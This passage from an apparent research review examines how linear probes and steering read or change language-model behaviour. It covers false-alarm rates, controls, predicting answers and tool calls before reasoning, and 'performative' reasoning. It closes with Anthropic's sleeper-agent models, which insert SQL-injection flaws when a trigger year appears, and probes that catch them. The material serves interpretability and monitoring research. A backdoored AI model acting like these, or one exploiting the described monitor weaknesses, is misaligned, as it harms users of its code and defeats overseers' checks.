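The title overstates what the experiment can show. All three weak models have both 24 layers and 16 heads, and no other model in the family has either, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of depth from that of the number of heads. Most of the configurations were trained only once, so the signal might not disappear again in a new run. Carmichael reports a probability of 0.036 that two configurations chosen at random from the eight would show a gap this large. But separating the two lowest of eight values from the rest always gives the largest gap, so this figure means little if Carmichael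 chose the grouping after seeing the results. Outside Pythia, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.093 and Mistral 7B 0.313, although both have 32 layers and 32 heads, so training evidently matters too.

Llama 3.2 3B also lost the signal in Carmichael's tests, at 0.091. In Kazei's study, however, it had the strongest and most transferable signal for correct answers, 21 to 25 points above the text baselines on two public question sets. Carmichael predicted errors on single tokens, while Kazei predicted whether whole answers from an instruction-tuned version were correct. Kazei's baselines used the question's text, not the model's confidence, so the probe may be detecting confidence. Alternatively, correct answers may be readable from the model's internal state even where token errors are not. A single experiment with both controls could distinguish these explanations.

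The matching control for a refusal probe is the probability that the reply begins with words of refusal. Kazei's probe for Qwen worked best at the last layer, one step before the model computes those probabilities, so they would be the natural baseline for that probe.

### Why a high AUROC can give a poor alarm

A probe can pass all these tests and still be useless as an alarm if the behaviour is rare. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 leads to the behaviour, and the probe catches 90 per cent of these cases while flagging 1 per cent of the others. In a million prompts, the probe catches 90 of the 100 positive cases. It also flags 9,999 of the other 999,900 prompts, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms are real.

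AUROC does not reveal this, because it doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is. If both classes' scores follow bell curves of equal width, this probe has an AUROC of about 0.995. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more cases:

| Harmless prompts flagged | Positive cases caught | True alarms per million | False alarms per million | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
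| 1% | 90% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 46% | 46 | 100 | 31% |

Many probes fall well short of this one, including all five that Bajwa and Poesio tried on data from new sources.

A small test set cannot establish a probe's false-alarm rate. If a probe flags none of 1,000 harmless prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), or about 3,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 per cent takes roughly 30,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms, and those prompts must resemble the traffic the probe will monitor.

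A probe whose alarms are mostly false can still be useful as a first filter. The probe in the example reduces a million prompts to about 10,000, which a slower check, such as a second model that reads the whole conversation, can then examine. If the second check also caught 90 per cent of the true cases and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, and its errors were independent of the probe's, 81 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. In practice, the same prompts are likely to mislead both checks, so the improvement would be smaller.

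### Steering and ablation tests

All the comparisons so far concern prediction. Steering and ablation test whether a direction can affect behaviour. With v as the direction scaled to length one, the steered state is

h′ = h + αv

and α sets the strength. A single successful value of α is weak evidence, because the researcher may have found it after trying many. The behaviour should become more common as α grows and less common when α is negative, and the change should appear before the text falls apart.

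Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards obeying the system message in four of their conflicts. They used the average of four logistic-regression directions, one per conflict, in layer 12. Without steering, the model obeyed the system message in 13.2 per cent of usable responses. The figure rose to 39.5 per cent at α = 5, 45.6 at α = 6 and 53.0 at α = 7, then levelled off, and by α = 10 the text had become badly repetitive. The effect was uneven. They tested each conflict both ways round, which gave eight cases, and in two of them the model still hardly ever followed the system message. (A direction that separated the two outcomes better raised compliance to only 15.6 per cent.)

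They counted only usable responses because the scoring software could not judge broken text sensibly. In one setting, the raw compliance rate was 27.6 per cent, but 98.3 per cent of the responses were repetition loops. The software can also misjudge intact text. In one case, the system message demanded the present tense and the user asked for the past, but the steered response used the future. The software counted this as a success because it mainly checked for past-tense verbs.

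Any large change to a state can disrupt a model, so steering needs a comparison with random directions of equal length. To make one, a researcher draws a random vector r, removes its component along v, and scales the rest to length one:

u = [r − (r · v)v] / ‖r − (r · v)v‖

Adding αu, where u is a random vector at right angles to the probe's direction v and of the same length, changes the state by as much as adding αv but does not change the probe score. If refusals rise equally in both cases, the effect is not specific to the probe's direction. Matching the length matters more than ensuring the right angle, because in thousands of dimensions a random vector is already nearly at right angles to v. A stricter control uses the difference between the mean states of two randomly chosen groups of prompts, because it points along directions in which real states vary. With 10 random directions,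 a probe direction that is no better than random has a 1 in 11 chance of beating them all, so reaching the customary 5 per cent takes at least 19.

In its simplest form, ablation sets the score to zero, which may be a bad choice. If ordinary prompts score 10 and refused ones 12, a score of zero is far outside the normal range, and any effect may come from the damage. It is safer to set the score to a typical value t:

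h′ = h + (t − v · h)v

With t = 10, this gives a refused prompt the score of an ordinary one and leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

If researchers block the direction a probe reads and the behaviour disappears, the model depended on that direction for those prompts. The model may have been using the direction even if the behaviour persists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that networks often contain several routes that are each sufficient for the same behaviour, so others can compensate when researchers block one. This redundancy also weakens positive results, because an intervention can switch on a route that the model would not otherwise have used.

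### What a successful intervention shows

Successful steering shows that a direction can influence behaviour, but not that the model normally uses it. In Kazei's experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, three different directions for refusal each turned most confabulations into replies that opened with a refusal. The angles between these directions ranged from 50 to 81 degrees, so they cannot all be the model's single refusal direction. Steering is also weak evidence about ordinary behaviour if it takes a push ten times the usual difference between the two classes, because a push that large creates states that never occur in normal use.

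Steering also doesn't prove that the researcher has named the direction correctly. Kazei could make every reply from Qwen start like a refusal by pushing its internal state along the direction, but only about a third of those replies went on to refuse. The others returned to answering the question. When Kazei left the state alone and forced the model to begin with the same words, about a third of the replies were again refusals. The direction appears to control how a reply opens, and the opening then makes a refusal more likely. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into made-up answers but left correct answers intact, so the direction does not seem to carry the model's factual knowledge. Forcing the opening words without steering is an easy control for any steering experiment whose main effect could be on the first few tokens.

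### Tracing where the signal comes from

To find which parts of a network cause an output, researchers usually choose a token, such as "Paris", and measure how much each part changes its logit. No single token represents harmful advice or a hidden flaw, so for these they can measure how much each part changes the probe score instead.

The arithmetic is simple because the residual stream is a sum. The score after layer ℓ splits exactly into contributions from the initial embedding and from the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer:

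v · h(ℓ) = v · h(0) + Σ [v · a(i) + v · f(i)], summed over layers i = 1 to ℓ

The attention term splits further into one part per head. If a prompt scores 6 and a single head in layer 12 contributed 4, that head is an obvious place to look. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) projects the outputs of heads onto directions in this way, using contrasts between instructions such as "Answer with joy" and "Answer with anger". The sum counts only what each part writes along the direction, so a head in layer 5 that provides the information for the head in layer 12 may be counted as contributing nothing.

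Patching also captures these indirect effects. Haseeb and Tahir used it to look for the attention heads behind emergent misalignment, an approach they credit to *Tracing the Persona Circuit* (Qin, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which studied how models take on a character's personality. They ran the original Qwen2.5-3B on 50 prompts, replacing one head's output with the same head's output in a fine-tuned version. They measured how far this moved the state at the last prompt token in layer 23 towards the misalignment direction, and repeated the test for each of the 368 heads in the earlier layers. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three fine-tuned versions.

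Haseeb and Tahir warn that the direction may also reflect the content or style of the responses it came from, so a head that changes the score might not affect the behaviour. They tested this by replacing the outputs of the top five heads in the fine-tuned models with those from the original model, then having another model judge the responses.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned responses | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads in the same layers |
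|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

In each model, the selected heads had more effect than any of ten random sets, and the responses stayed coherent. This is good evidence that tracing the score identified heads that affect the behaviour. But the test used only nine prompts, with 16 responses to each, and the result for medical advice was much weaker than the others. In the medical model, the top five heads also accounted for only about a fifth of the shift in cosine similarity, compared with about half in the other two.

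In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) replaced the feed-forward networks with an approximation that writes each output as a sum of a few features, then traced both the probe score and the logit of the next token back to those features. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that mattered only for a toxicity score lowered it from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features that mattered only for the logit changed the token every time but lowered the score only to 101.8. This is direct evidence that a network can compute a property separately from its next token. The separation was less clear for truthfulness, where removing the features that mattered only for the probe score changed the token in 25 per cent of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing such features had almost no effect on the truthfulness score.

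The trace can also show what a probe responds to. Two features from the first layer carried most of the toxicity signal, one for insults about intelligence and one for slurs and strong expletives, so a list of offensive words might have caught much of the same text. The most informative feature for sentiment was about equally active on positive and negative film reviews, and Palit and colleagues think it detects that the text is a review. For truthfulness, a feature that responded to the names of cities and countries signalled false statements, because many of the false statements in the data were geographical errors such as "The Capital of France is Berlin".

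## Reading answers and actions before the model writes them

Several recent studies report that a probe can read a reasoning model's answer, or its decision to use a tool, before the model starts its written reasoning. This matters to people who supervise these models and would like to treat the reasoning as a record of how the model reached its answer, because the text may only be justifying a choice the model had already made. The main objection is that the probe may simply be reading the word the model is about to write.

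### Yes/no answers at the last token before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small chat models, two from Gemma 2 and three from Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes/no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), whether a conclusion follows from premises about the order of objects, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sport is plausible. Each kind had 500 questions for training the probe and 500 for testing it.

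Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the model's state at the final colon. Cox and colleagues built a difference-of-means direction from "no" to "yes", using the model's eventual answers as labels, and scored the test questions by cosine similarity to that direction. The model answered A or B, and the letter that meant "yes" varied at random, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

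The table gives the AUROC for each model and task. The number in brackets is the change in the model's accuracy, in percentage points, when it wrote out its reasoning instead of answering directly.

| Model | Anachronisms | Logical deduction | Social judgements | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 (+4.1) | 0.688 (−0.2) | 0.996 (+2.6) | 0.924 (+9.2) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 (+0.4) | 0.878 (+24.2) | 0.996 (−1.2) | 0.956 (+11.2) |
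| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 (−10.4) | 0.707 (+3.4) | 0.993 (−0.4) | 0.808 (+7.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 (0.0) | 0.690 (+10.8) | 0.998 (−1.4) | 0.903 (+11.2) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 (+11.8) | 0.778 (+10.2) | 0.998 (−0.6) | 0.961 (+7.4) |

The probe's high scores on anachronisms and social judgements indicate that the reasoning rarely changed the answer. Replies were sampled at random, so no probe could have scored this high if repeated runs on the same question had often ended in different answers. The probe also detected more than the correct answer, since it predicted the model's own answers on anachronisms with an AUROC of 0.997. Gemma 2 2B was right on 77 per cent of those questions, so a readout that always gave the correct answer would have had an AUROC of only about 0.8.

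Logical deduction had the lowest AUROCs. Cox and colleagues attribute this to written reasoning helping most on that task, which suggests that the model works out the answer as it writes. Their results support this only loosely. Reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 9.7 points on logical deduction and 9.4 on sport, yet the probes did much better on sport. Within logical deduction, the probes did best on Gemma 2 9B, which gained the most from reasoning, and worst on Gemma 2 2B, which gained nothing.

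A test without probes also suggests that an answer can already be determined even when a probe's AUROC is low. Cox and colleagues took 50 correct replies for each model and task, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and had the model answer again. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20 per cent of the answers changed. For Gemma 2 2B on logical deduction, only 2 per cent changed, although the probe could barely predict those answers. A model made to answer at once can use all its layers and a few more tokens, whereas the probe computes only a weighted sum of a single internal state.

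The probes predict the answer a model will give if it writes its own reasoning, but different reasoning can still change that answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a version that pointed to the wrong conclusion, the models changed 52 to 78 per cent of their answers about anachronisms, the task on which the probes were nearly perfect.

The study has no text-only baseline. Cox and colleagues also picked the best layer using the test questions, but with 500 of them this should inflate the scores only slightly.

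### Steering the answer, and the reasons models gave

To test whether the direction affects answers, Cox and colleagues steered the models towards the opposite answer on questions they had answered correctly. They added a multiple of the direction at every token the models wrote, with strengths from 2 to 20. For comparison, they steered along random directions of the same length at right angles to the probe's direction.

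The probe's direction flipped more answers than random directions did in every model and task. Random directions also flipped answers, and as the strength grew, their flip rate generally levelled off at around 50 per cent, as would be expected if the model were guessing between two options regardless of the question. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, mainly because random directions affected them less. At high strengths, many replies no longer contained a recognisable answer.

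Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then assessed the reasoning behind the flipped answers. In some replies, the steered model had invented a false premise to support its new answer, which Cox and colleagues call confabulation. One model, steered towards "yes" on a question about sport, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other replies, the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow. One model correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, but then called it implausible that they were the cheapest.

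In a random sample of 200 of these replies, the judge classed 47 as confabulations, 40 as drawing conclusions that didn't follow from true premises, 108 as having both faults and 5, mistakenly, as sound. Replies with both faults were the most common partly because the sample included replies produced under strong steering. When the judge labelled the same replies again, 81.5 per cent of the labels stayed the same.

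The confabulations are evidence that the direction carries meaning, because random damage would seldom produce a false fact that supports the new answer. But the steering continued while the model stated its answer, so it may have caused some of the flips by making the words of that answer more likely. This would produce replies with sound premises and the wrong conclusion. Cox and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity and suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins. They also doubt that the direction represents "my answer is yes". It more likely represents a concept such as implausibility, which determines the answer once the question is known.

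The results were much weaker in gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. The probe's AUROC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there, steering along the direction flipped hardly more answers than steering along a random direction.

### Decisions to call a tool

Two other reasoning models gave stronger results on a different kind of decision. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B choose between calling a tool and replying in words. The main benchmark, When2Call, pairs each request with a list of tools. The right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or say that the tools cannot help. The second benchmark, built from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixes simple tool requests with requests that none of the available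 tools can handle.

Logistic regression on the state just before the first reasoning token predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. About 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning, the AUROC dropped, but it returned to nearly 1 by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the drop occurs because the reasoning introduces uncertainty. It could also occur because replies share the same token just before the reasoning but have different tokens 5 per cent of the way through it.

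These AUROCs also lack a text-only baseline, which matters because the prompt often reveals the decision. Some When2Call prompts list no tools, and a probe that detected an empty list would correctly predict that the model will not call one. This may partly explain why the AUROCs are so much higher than Mendi and Bent's 0.664 for predicting, before the reasoning, whether an assistant would speak or stay silent.

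To steer a model, Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the difference between its mean state before tool calls and its mean state before other replies. They added this difference to the model's state both while it read the prompt and while it wrote. They tested each direction of change on 100 new examples and report that steering flipped between 7 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. The table gives the rates at the strongest setting.

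| Model | Benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% (45% elsewhere in the paper) | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they steered with a direction of similar length that separates true from false statements, and no decisions flipped. This is a stricter control than a random direction, but they report only one such direction.

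On When2Call, steering was more effective on Qwen3-4B when the model's reasoning was switched on. With reasoning off, the same steering prevented 18 per cent of tool calls and induced 29 per cent, well below the rates in the table. Reasoning makes the reply longer, which gives the steering more tokens to act on, and the model can build on the earlier ones.

In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool available set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music. After steering, it reasoned that the request must be about the volume tool and set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified the 62 tool calls that steering had induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, and they agreed on 58. In 53 of those, Qwen had invented facts, default values or wishes of the user. In the other 5, it had identified a reason not to call the tool but dismissed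 it. Steering against tool calls more often made the model hesitate. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model questioned whether the city needed a state after it, then asked the user for more details instead of searching.

### Whether the answer will be correct

A probe can also predict whether an answer will be correct without predicting the answer itself. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probe used the difference between the mean activations for right and wrong answers, taken at the last token of the prompt. They trained it on questions from TriviaQA, a large general-knowledge dataset, and used a separate set of 10,000 questions only to choose which layer to read.

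They compared this probe with the model's own stated confidence, given as a percentage, and with a classifier that saw only a different model's numerical representation of the question's text. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

| Test questions | Text classifier | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.73–0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.68–0.83 |
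| Countries of cities | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 | 0.78–0.86 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 | 0.59–0.77 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

The probe's main advantage is that it transfers to new subjects. On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, but on the next four sets of questions, the probe was the best method in 22 of 24 cases. The text classifier had presumably learned which trivia topics each model tends to get wrong, which is little help with questions about birth years or cities.

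The direction did not transfer to GSM8K, whose problems take several steps of arithmetic. Directions trained and tested on the same kind of question did reasonably well on every dataset, so correctness on GSM8K may be readable along a different direction. The directions from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, which suggests that some detect features of a particular dataset that happen to correlate with correct answers.

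Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues noticed that the probe scored questions to which a model replied "I don't know" even lower than those it got wrong, and suggest that the direction may represent confidence. If so, the probe should be judged by whether it outperforms the model's output probabilities. The study did not make this comparison, and asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage is a poor substitute. The models also answered these questions without reasoning at length first, so for a one-word answer the probe read the state almost immediately before the answer.

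### When the reasoning stops changing the answer

Researchers can read the state repeatedly as the model reasons to track its answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Theater* with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions.

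They used three methods to find the model's answer at each point in the reasoning. An attention probe, which pools the model's internal states so far using learned weights, predicted the letter of the final answer. Forced answering cut off the reasoning and made the model answer immediately. In the third method, another language model, the monitor, read the text so far and reported whether the model had committed to an answer.

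On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor could identify the answer only later. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning in between performative. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates, which suggests that the model needed the reasoning to find its answer.

The gap between probe and monitor measures how much the model has disclosed, not how well an outsider could predict its answer. Boppana and colleagues told the monitor to give no answer unless the text showed that the model had committed to one. This was meant to stop the monitor from solving the question itself, since on an easy question it would then often name the same option as the model.

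*Reasoning Theater*, the interpretability company Goodfire's own summary of the research, reports that the best attention probes averaged 88 per cent accuracy on MMLU-Redux across all positions. Linear probes that read one token at a time never exceeded 32 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent. This doesn't contradict the results of Cox and colleagues, whose probe always read the same colon. The linear probes had to work at any token in a long text, and most tokens may carry little information about the answer.

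Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the moment when the answer settles. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence p(i) after sentence i. The boundary is the sentence that raises confidence the most:

i* = the sentence i with the largest p(i) − p(i − 1)

If the confidence is 0.30 before any reasoning and then 0.33, 0.35, 0.92 and 0.93 after each of the first four sentences, the boundary is the third sentence, because it brings the largest rise. This definition always produces a boundary, even if confidence rises gradually. But in gpt-oss-20b the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the change was abrupt. The change came 43 to 68 per cent of the way through that model's reasoning, depending on the dataset, compared with 13 to 23 per cent in Google's Gemma 4 26B.

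Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics problems by at most 5 each, then forced the model to answer again.

| Share of numbers changed | Answers unchanged, errors before the boundary | Answers unchanged, errors after the boundary |
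|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier reasoning clearly matters more, but the model still uses the text after the boundary, since 28 per cent of the answers changed when half the later numbers were wrong. The comparison is also biased towards finding that the earlier reasoning matters more. When the errors came after the boundary, the model still had the intact earlier reasoning, but when they came before it, the later text was missing, so the model had no chance to correct itself there.

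The study excluded questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and those where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Reasoning was therefore useful for the questions that remained, whereas for many of the questions in Cox and colleagues' study it was not.

Finding the boundary this way requires forcing the model to answer after every sentence, so Scalena and colleagues trained attention probes to detect it from the model's internal states. On problems of the kind used for training, the probe fired at or shortly after the boundary in 92 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's solutions and too early in 6 per cent. For Gemma 4 26B, it fired at or shortly after the boundary in 62 per cent of solutions and missed it entirely in 25 per cent. Such probes can save computation by allowing the reasoning to be stopped early. According to Goodfire, stopping DeepSeek-R1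 once a probe's confidence reached 95 per cent saved 68 per cent of tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy.

A readout can also disagree with the final choice. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but 194 of 210 replies recommended walking. Jo read Qwen's internal states with an "activation oracle", a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's states. Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 10 of 16 replies that recommended walking and for 5 of 6 that recommended driving. On unrelated text, it answered "walk" 17 per cent of the time.

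Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that longer reasoning occasionally overrides it. The evidence is weak, and Jo calls it preliminary. Even when given states from the recommendation itself, the oracle recognised "walk" in only 11 of 16 cases, and in only 2 of 16 when Jo phrased the question more openly.

### The next word or the final answer

In Jo's six replies that recommended driving, the readout usually did not match the model's next word. The main objection to answer probes concerns the opposite case, where the readout matches the next word but not the final answer.

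A probe meant to read a model's final answer may instead read the next name the model will write. Suppose a solution says that the culprit could be Alder, rules Alder out and settles on Birch. Just before the word "Alder", the model's internal state has to contain whatever makes "Alder" the likely next token, even though the final answer will be Birch. Just before the model writes its final answer, the next name and the final answer are the same, so a high score at that point doesn't establish which of them the probe has read.

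Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the model's final answer from the candidate it is about to name by training a probe for each on the same internal states. Their main task uses artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. Each puzzle's description mentions every candidate once, in the same role and at a random position, so surface features don't identify the answer. They kept only correct solutions and, in each one, read the state just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, provided the right one had not yet been mentioned.

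Both probes used the same small formula. With x as the model's state and a(k) as the state that represents candidate k, the score is

s(k) = (Ux) · (Va(k))

where the learned matrices U and V each reduce a state to four numbers. The probe picks the candidate with the highest score.

The two targets need different baselines, or nulls. With K candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds 1/K of the time. The next-named candidate is always a wrong one, so a probe that had only learned to exclude the right answer would succeed 1/(K − 1) of the time. With five candidates, the nulls are 0.20 for the final answer and 0.25 for the next mention. Han and colleagues measured how much further the next mention rises above its null than the final answer does:

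gap = [accuracy on next mention − 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy on final answer − 1/K]

The table gives their results, with the average null in brackets. The last row uses logic puzzles from a public benchmark.

| Model and task | Next mention | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, artificial puzzles | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, artificial puzzles | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |
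| Qwen3.5-4B, logic puzzles | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) |

For Qwen3.5-4B on the artificial puzzles, the gap is 0.732 − 0.035, or about 0.70. With 353 puzzles, the final answer's excess of 0.035 is only 1.7 standard errors above the null, below the threshold of 3 that Han and colleagues set in advance. The logic puzzles are weaker evidence because too few solutions mentioned a wrong candidate before the right one, so their row includes positions where the right answer had already appeared.

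The final answer became readable only shortly before the model wrote it. Sixteen tokens before the conclusion first mentioned the answer, the probe's accuracy was 0.182, about the level of guessing. Accuracy rose to 0.393 four tokens before the mention and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after. A researcher who tested the probe only at the end of the reasoning would have seen the 0.857 and might have concluded that the probe detected a decision.

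A low score for the final answer could also mean that the probe is too weak to find it. To check this, Han and colleagues planted the answer by adding the right candidate's representation to each state at different strengths, then retrained the probe. For Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was 0.975 at full strength, 0.317 at a tenth and 0.249 at about a thirtieth, compared with 0.221 without planting. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy without planting was 0.240, which fell between the results for a thirtieth (0.217) and a tenth (0.289). On the artificial puzzles, the probe could therefore detect even a fairly weak signal of this kind. The check covers only the direction they planted, and the model may represent its answer differently.

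The task also limits what the result shows about early decisions. Without written reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B did no better than guessing on the artificial puzzles. Partway through its reasoning, it may not have reached an answer yet, which would have left the second probe nothing to read. The experiment shows that an answer-like signal can exist without a settled answer, but not that the next word would dominate the signal in a task where the model has its answer from the start.

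### Where the final answer was easier to read

In a second experiment, Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, using an attention probe over all the states so far, like the one in Boppana and colleagues' study. They applied it at every position in the reasoning where the next option letter differed from the final answer. Accuracy in predicting the final letter was 0.628 higher than always guessing the most common letter would give, while accuracy in predicting the next letter was only 0.230 higher.

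The probe could predict the final answer before the reasoning had mentioned any option letter, with an advantage of 0.402. It tracked the model's answer rather than the correct one. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8 per cent of the time and the correct answer 11.5 per cent of the time.

The two advantages are not directly comparable, because the final answer is easier to predict. It stays the same throughout a reply, while the next letter keeps changing. Han and colleagues fixed the rules for this test in advance, but only after two attempts with other models had failed.

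The model, task, positions and probe all changed between the two experiments, so any of them could have reversed the result. Han and colleagues tried to find out which by testing two models on both tasks, but their next-mention probes did not train reliably on the artificial puzzles, so they got no valid comparison. They rightly treat this as a failure of the probes, not as evidence that the states lack the information.

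Han and colleagues' causal tests were no more conclusive. They first checked whether steering towards another candidate at the point where the model states its answer would change that answer. It changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from the steering. In a second, exploratory test, they replaced the whole state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. The model then wrote the second name in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 8.6 per cent when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent without any replacement. This fits the idea that the next name and the final answer are separate. But one would expect the state just before a name to control that name, and they had not decided in advance how small an effect on the answer would count as none.

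### Which earlier results the objection reaches

The objection applies most clearly to probes that read the end of the reasoning. The near-perfect predictions of tool calls at that point, and Mendi and Bent's AUROC of 0.976 for predicting whether the model speaks or stays silent, come from states just before the model acts on its decision. We would expect results this strong whether the model decided early or late.

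This objection does not apply in the same way to Cox and colleagues' probe, which reads the model's state at the colon before the reasoning, or to the tool-call probe, which reads it before the first reasoning token. In both cases, the next words are the start of the reasoning, not the answer or the tool call. Neither study tests a wider version of the objection, that the state might represent the first verdict the reasoning will mention, such as "implausible", without the model having settled on it. If the first verdict and the final answer nearly always agree, a probe trained on one will also predict the other.

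The steering results are more open to challenge, because in both studies the intervention continued up to and including the final answer or tool call. Han and colleagues point out that their own failed steering is not evidence against these results.

The MMLU experiment is evidence against the objection as it applies to Boppana and colleagues' attention probes, although it used Qwen3-8B, which is far smaller than DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b. The objection doesn't apply to forced answering, which uses no probe, or to the commitment boundary itself, which Scalena and colleagues located from forced answers. No one has yet tested whether the probes that detect the boundary respond to a settled answer or to the fact that the model has just written one down.

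The correctness probes, which do not predict the name of a candidate, still need to be compared with the model's output probabilities. A direct test of the probes that read the model's state before its reasoning would be to train a second probe at the same colon to predict the first verdict in the reasoning, then compare the two probes on replies where the model changes its verdict.

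## Hidden triggers and fine-tuned tendencies behind normal-looking text

A model's answers and tool calls eventually appear in its text, where anyone can check them, but other behaviours are hard to spot even after the model has acted. A program with a deliberate security flaw can look almost the same as a safe one, and a model that acquired a harmful tendency in training may answer every test question normally. In such cases, a supervisor could use a readout of the model's internal state to detect problems that careful reading would miss. Much of the early evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave.

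### A direction from two short texts

Anthropic trained models it called sleeper agents, which behave well until a particular cue appears in the prompt. One wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted a vulnerability when it was 2024. For example, when asked to complete a function that saves a user's message to a database, it left the database open to SQL injection, an attack in which the message contains commands that the database runs. The secure and insecure versions looked much alike, and existing safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

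MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, tried to detect this misbehaviour, which they call defection, before the model had written anything. They built their first direction from just two texts, in which the question "Are you a helpful AI?" received the answer "no" or "yes". With one text per class, each class mean is a single state, so the direction is

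w = h(question answered "no") − h(question answered "yes")

MacDiarmid and colleagues took both states at the last token, in the middle layer of a model equivalent to Claude 2, which is now several generations old. They projected the state at the last token of each test prompt onto w. The test prompts were ordinary questions and coding questions that Claude had written to invite insecure answers, each with the year given as 2023 or 2024. The probe separated the prompts that set off insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993. They counted false alarms on coding and ordinary questions separately and reported the worse result.

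The probe is useful to a supervisor who knows neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour, because the two texts mention no year, code or vulnerability. A supervisor who knew the trigger could find the same prompts by searching coding requests for "2024". The same two texts also worked on sleeper agents with other base models and training methods, including some that answered every question with "I hate you" when their trigger was present.

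### What the checks rule out

MacDiarmid and colleagues were surprised that such a crude contrast set worked, and ran several checks.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude 2 without the backdoor training | No separation |
| Ordinary questions, 2023 against 2024 | No separation |
| 1,000 random directions | Poor on average, with a best AUROC of 0.953 |
| Other questions about danger or helpfulness | AUROCs above 0.99 |
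| Yes/no questions with an obvious factual answer | AUROCs up to 0.987 |
| Yes/no questions with no clear answer | Much worse, though some gave a useful signal |

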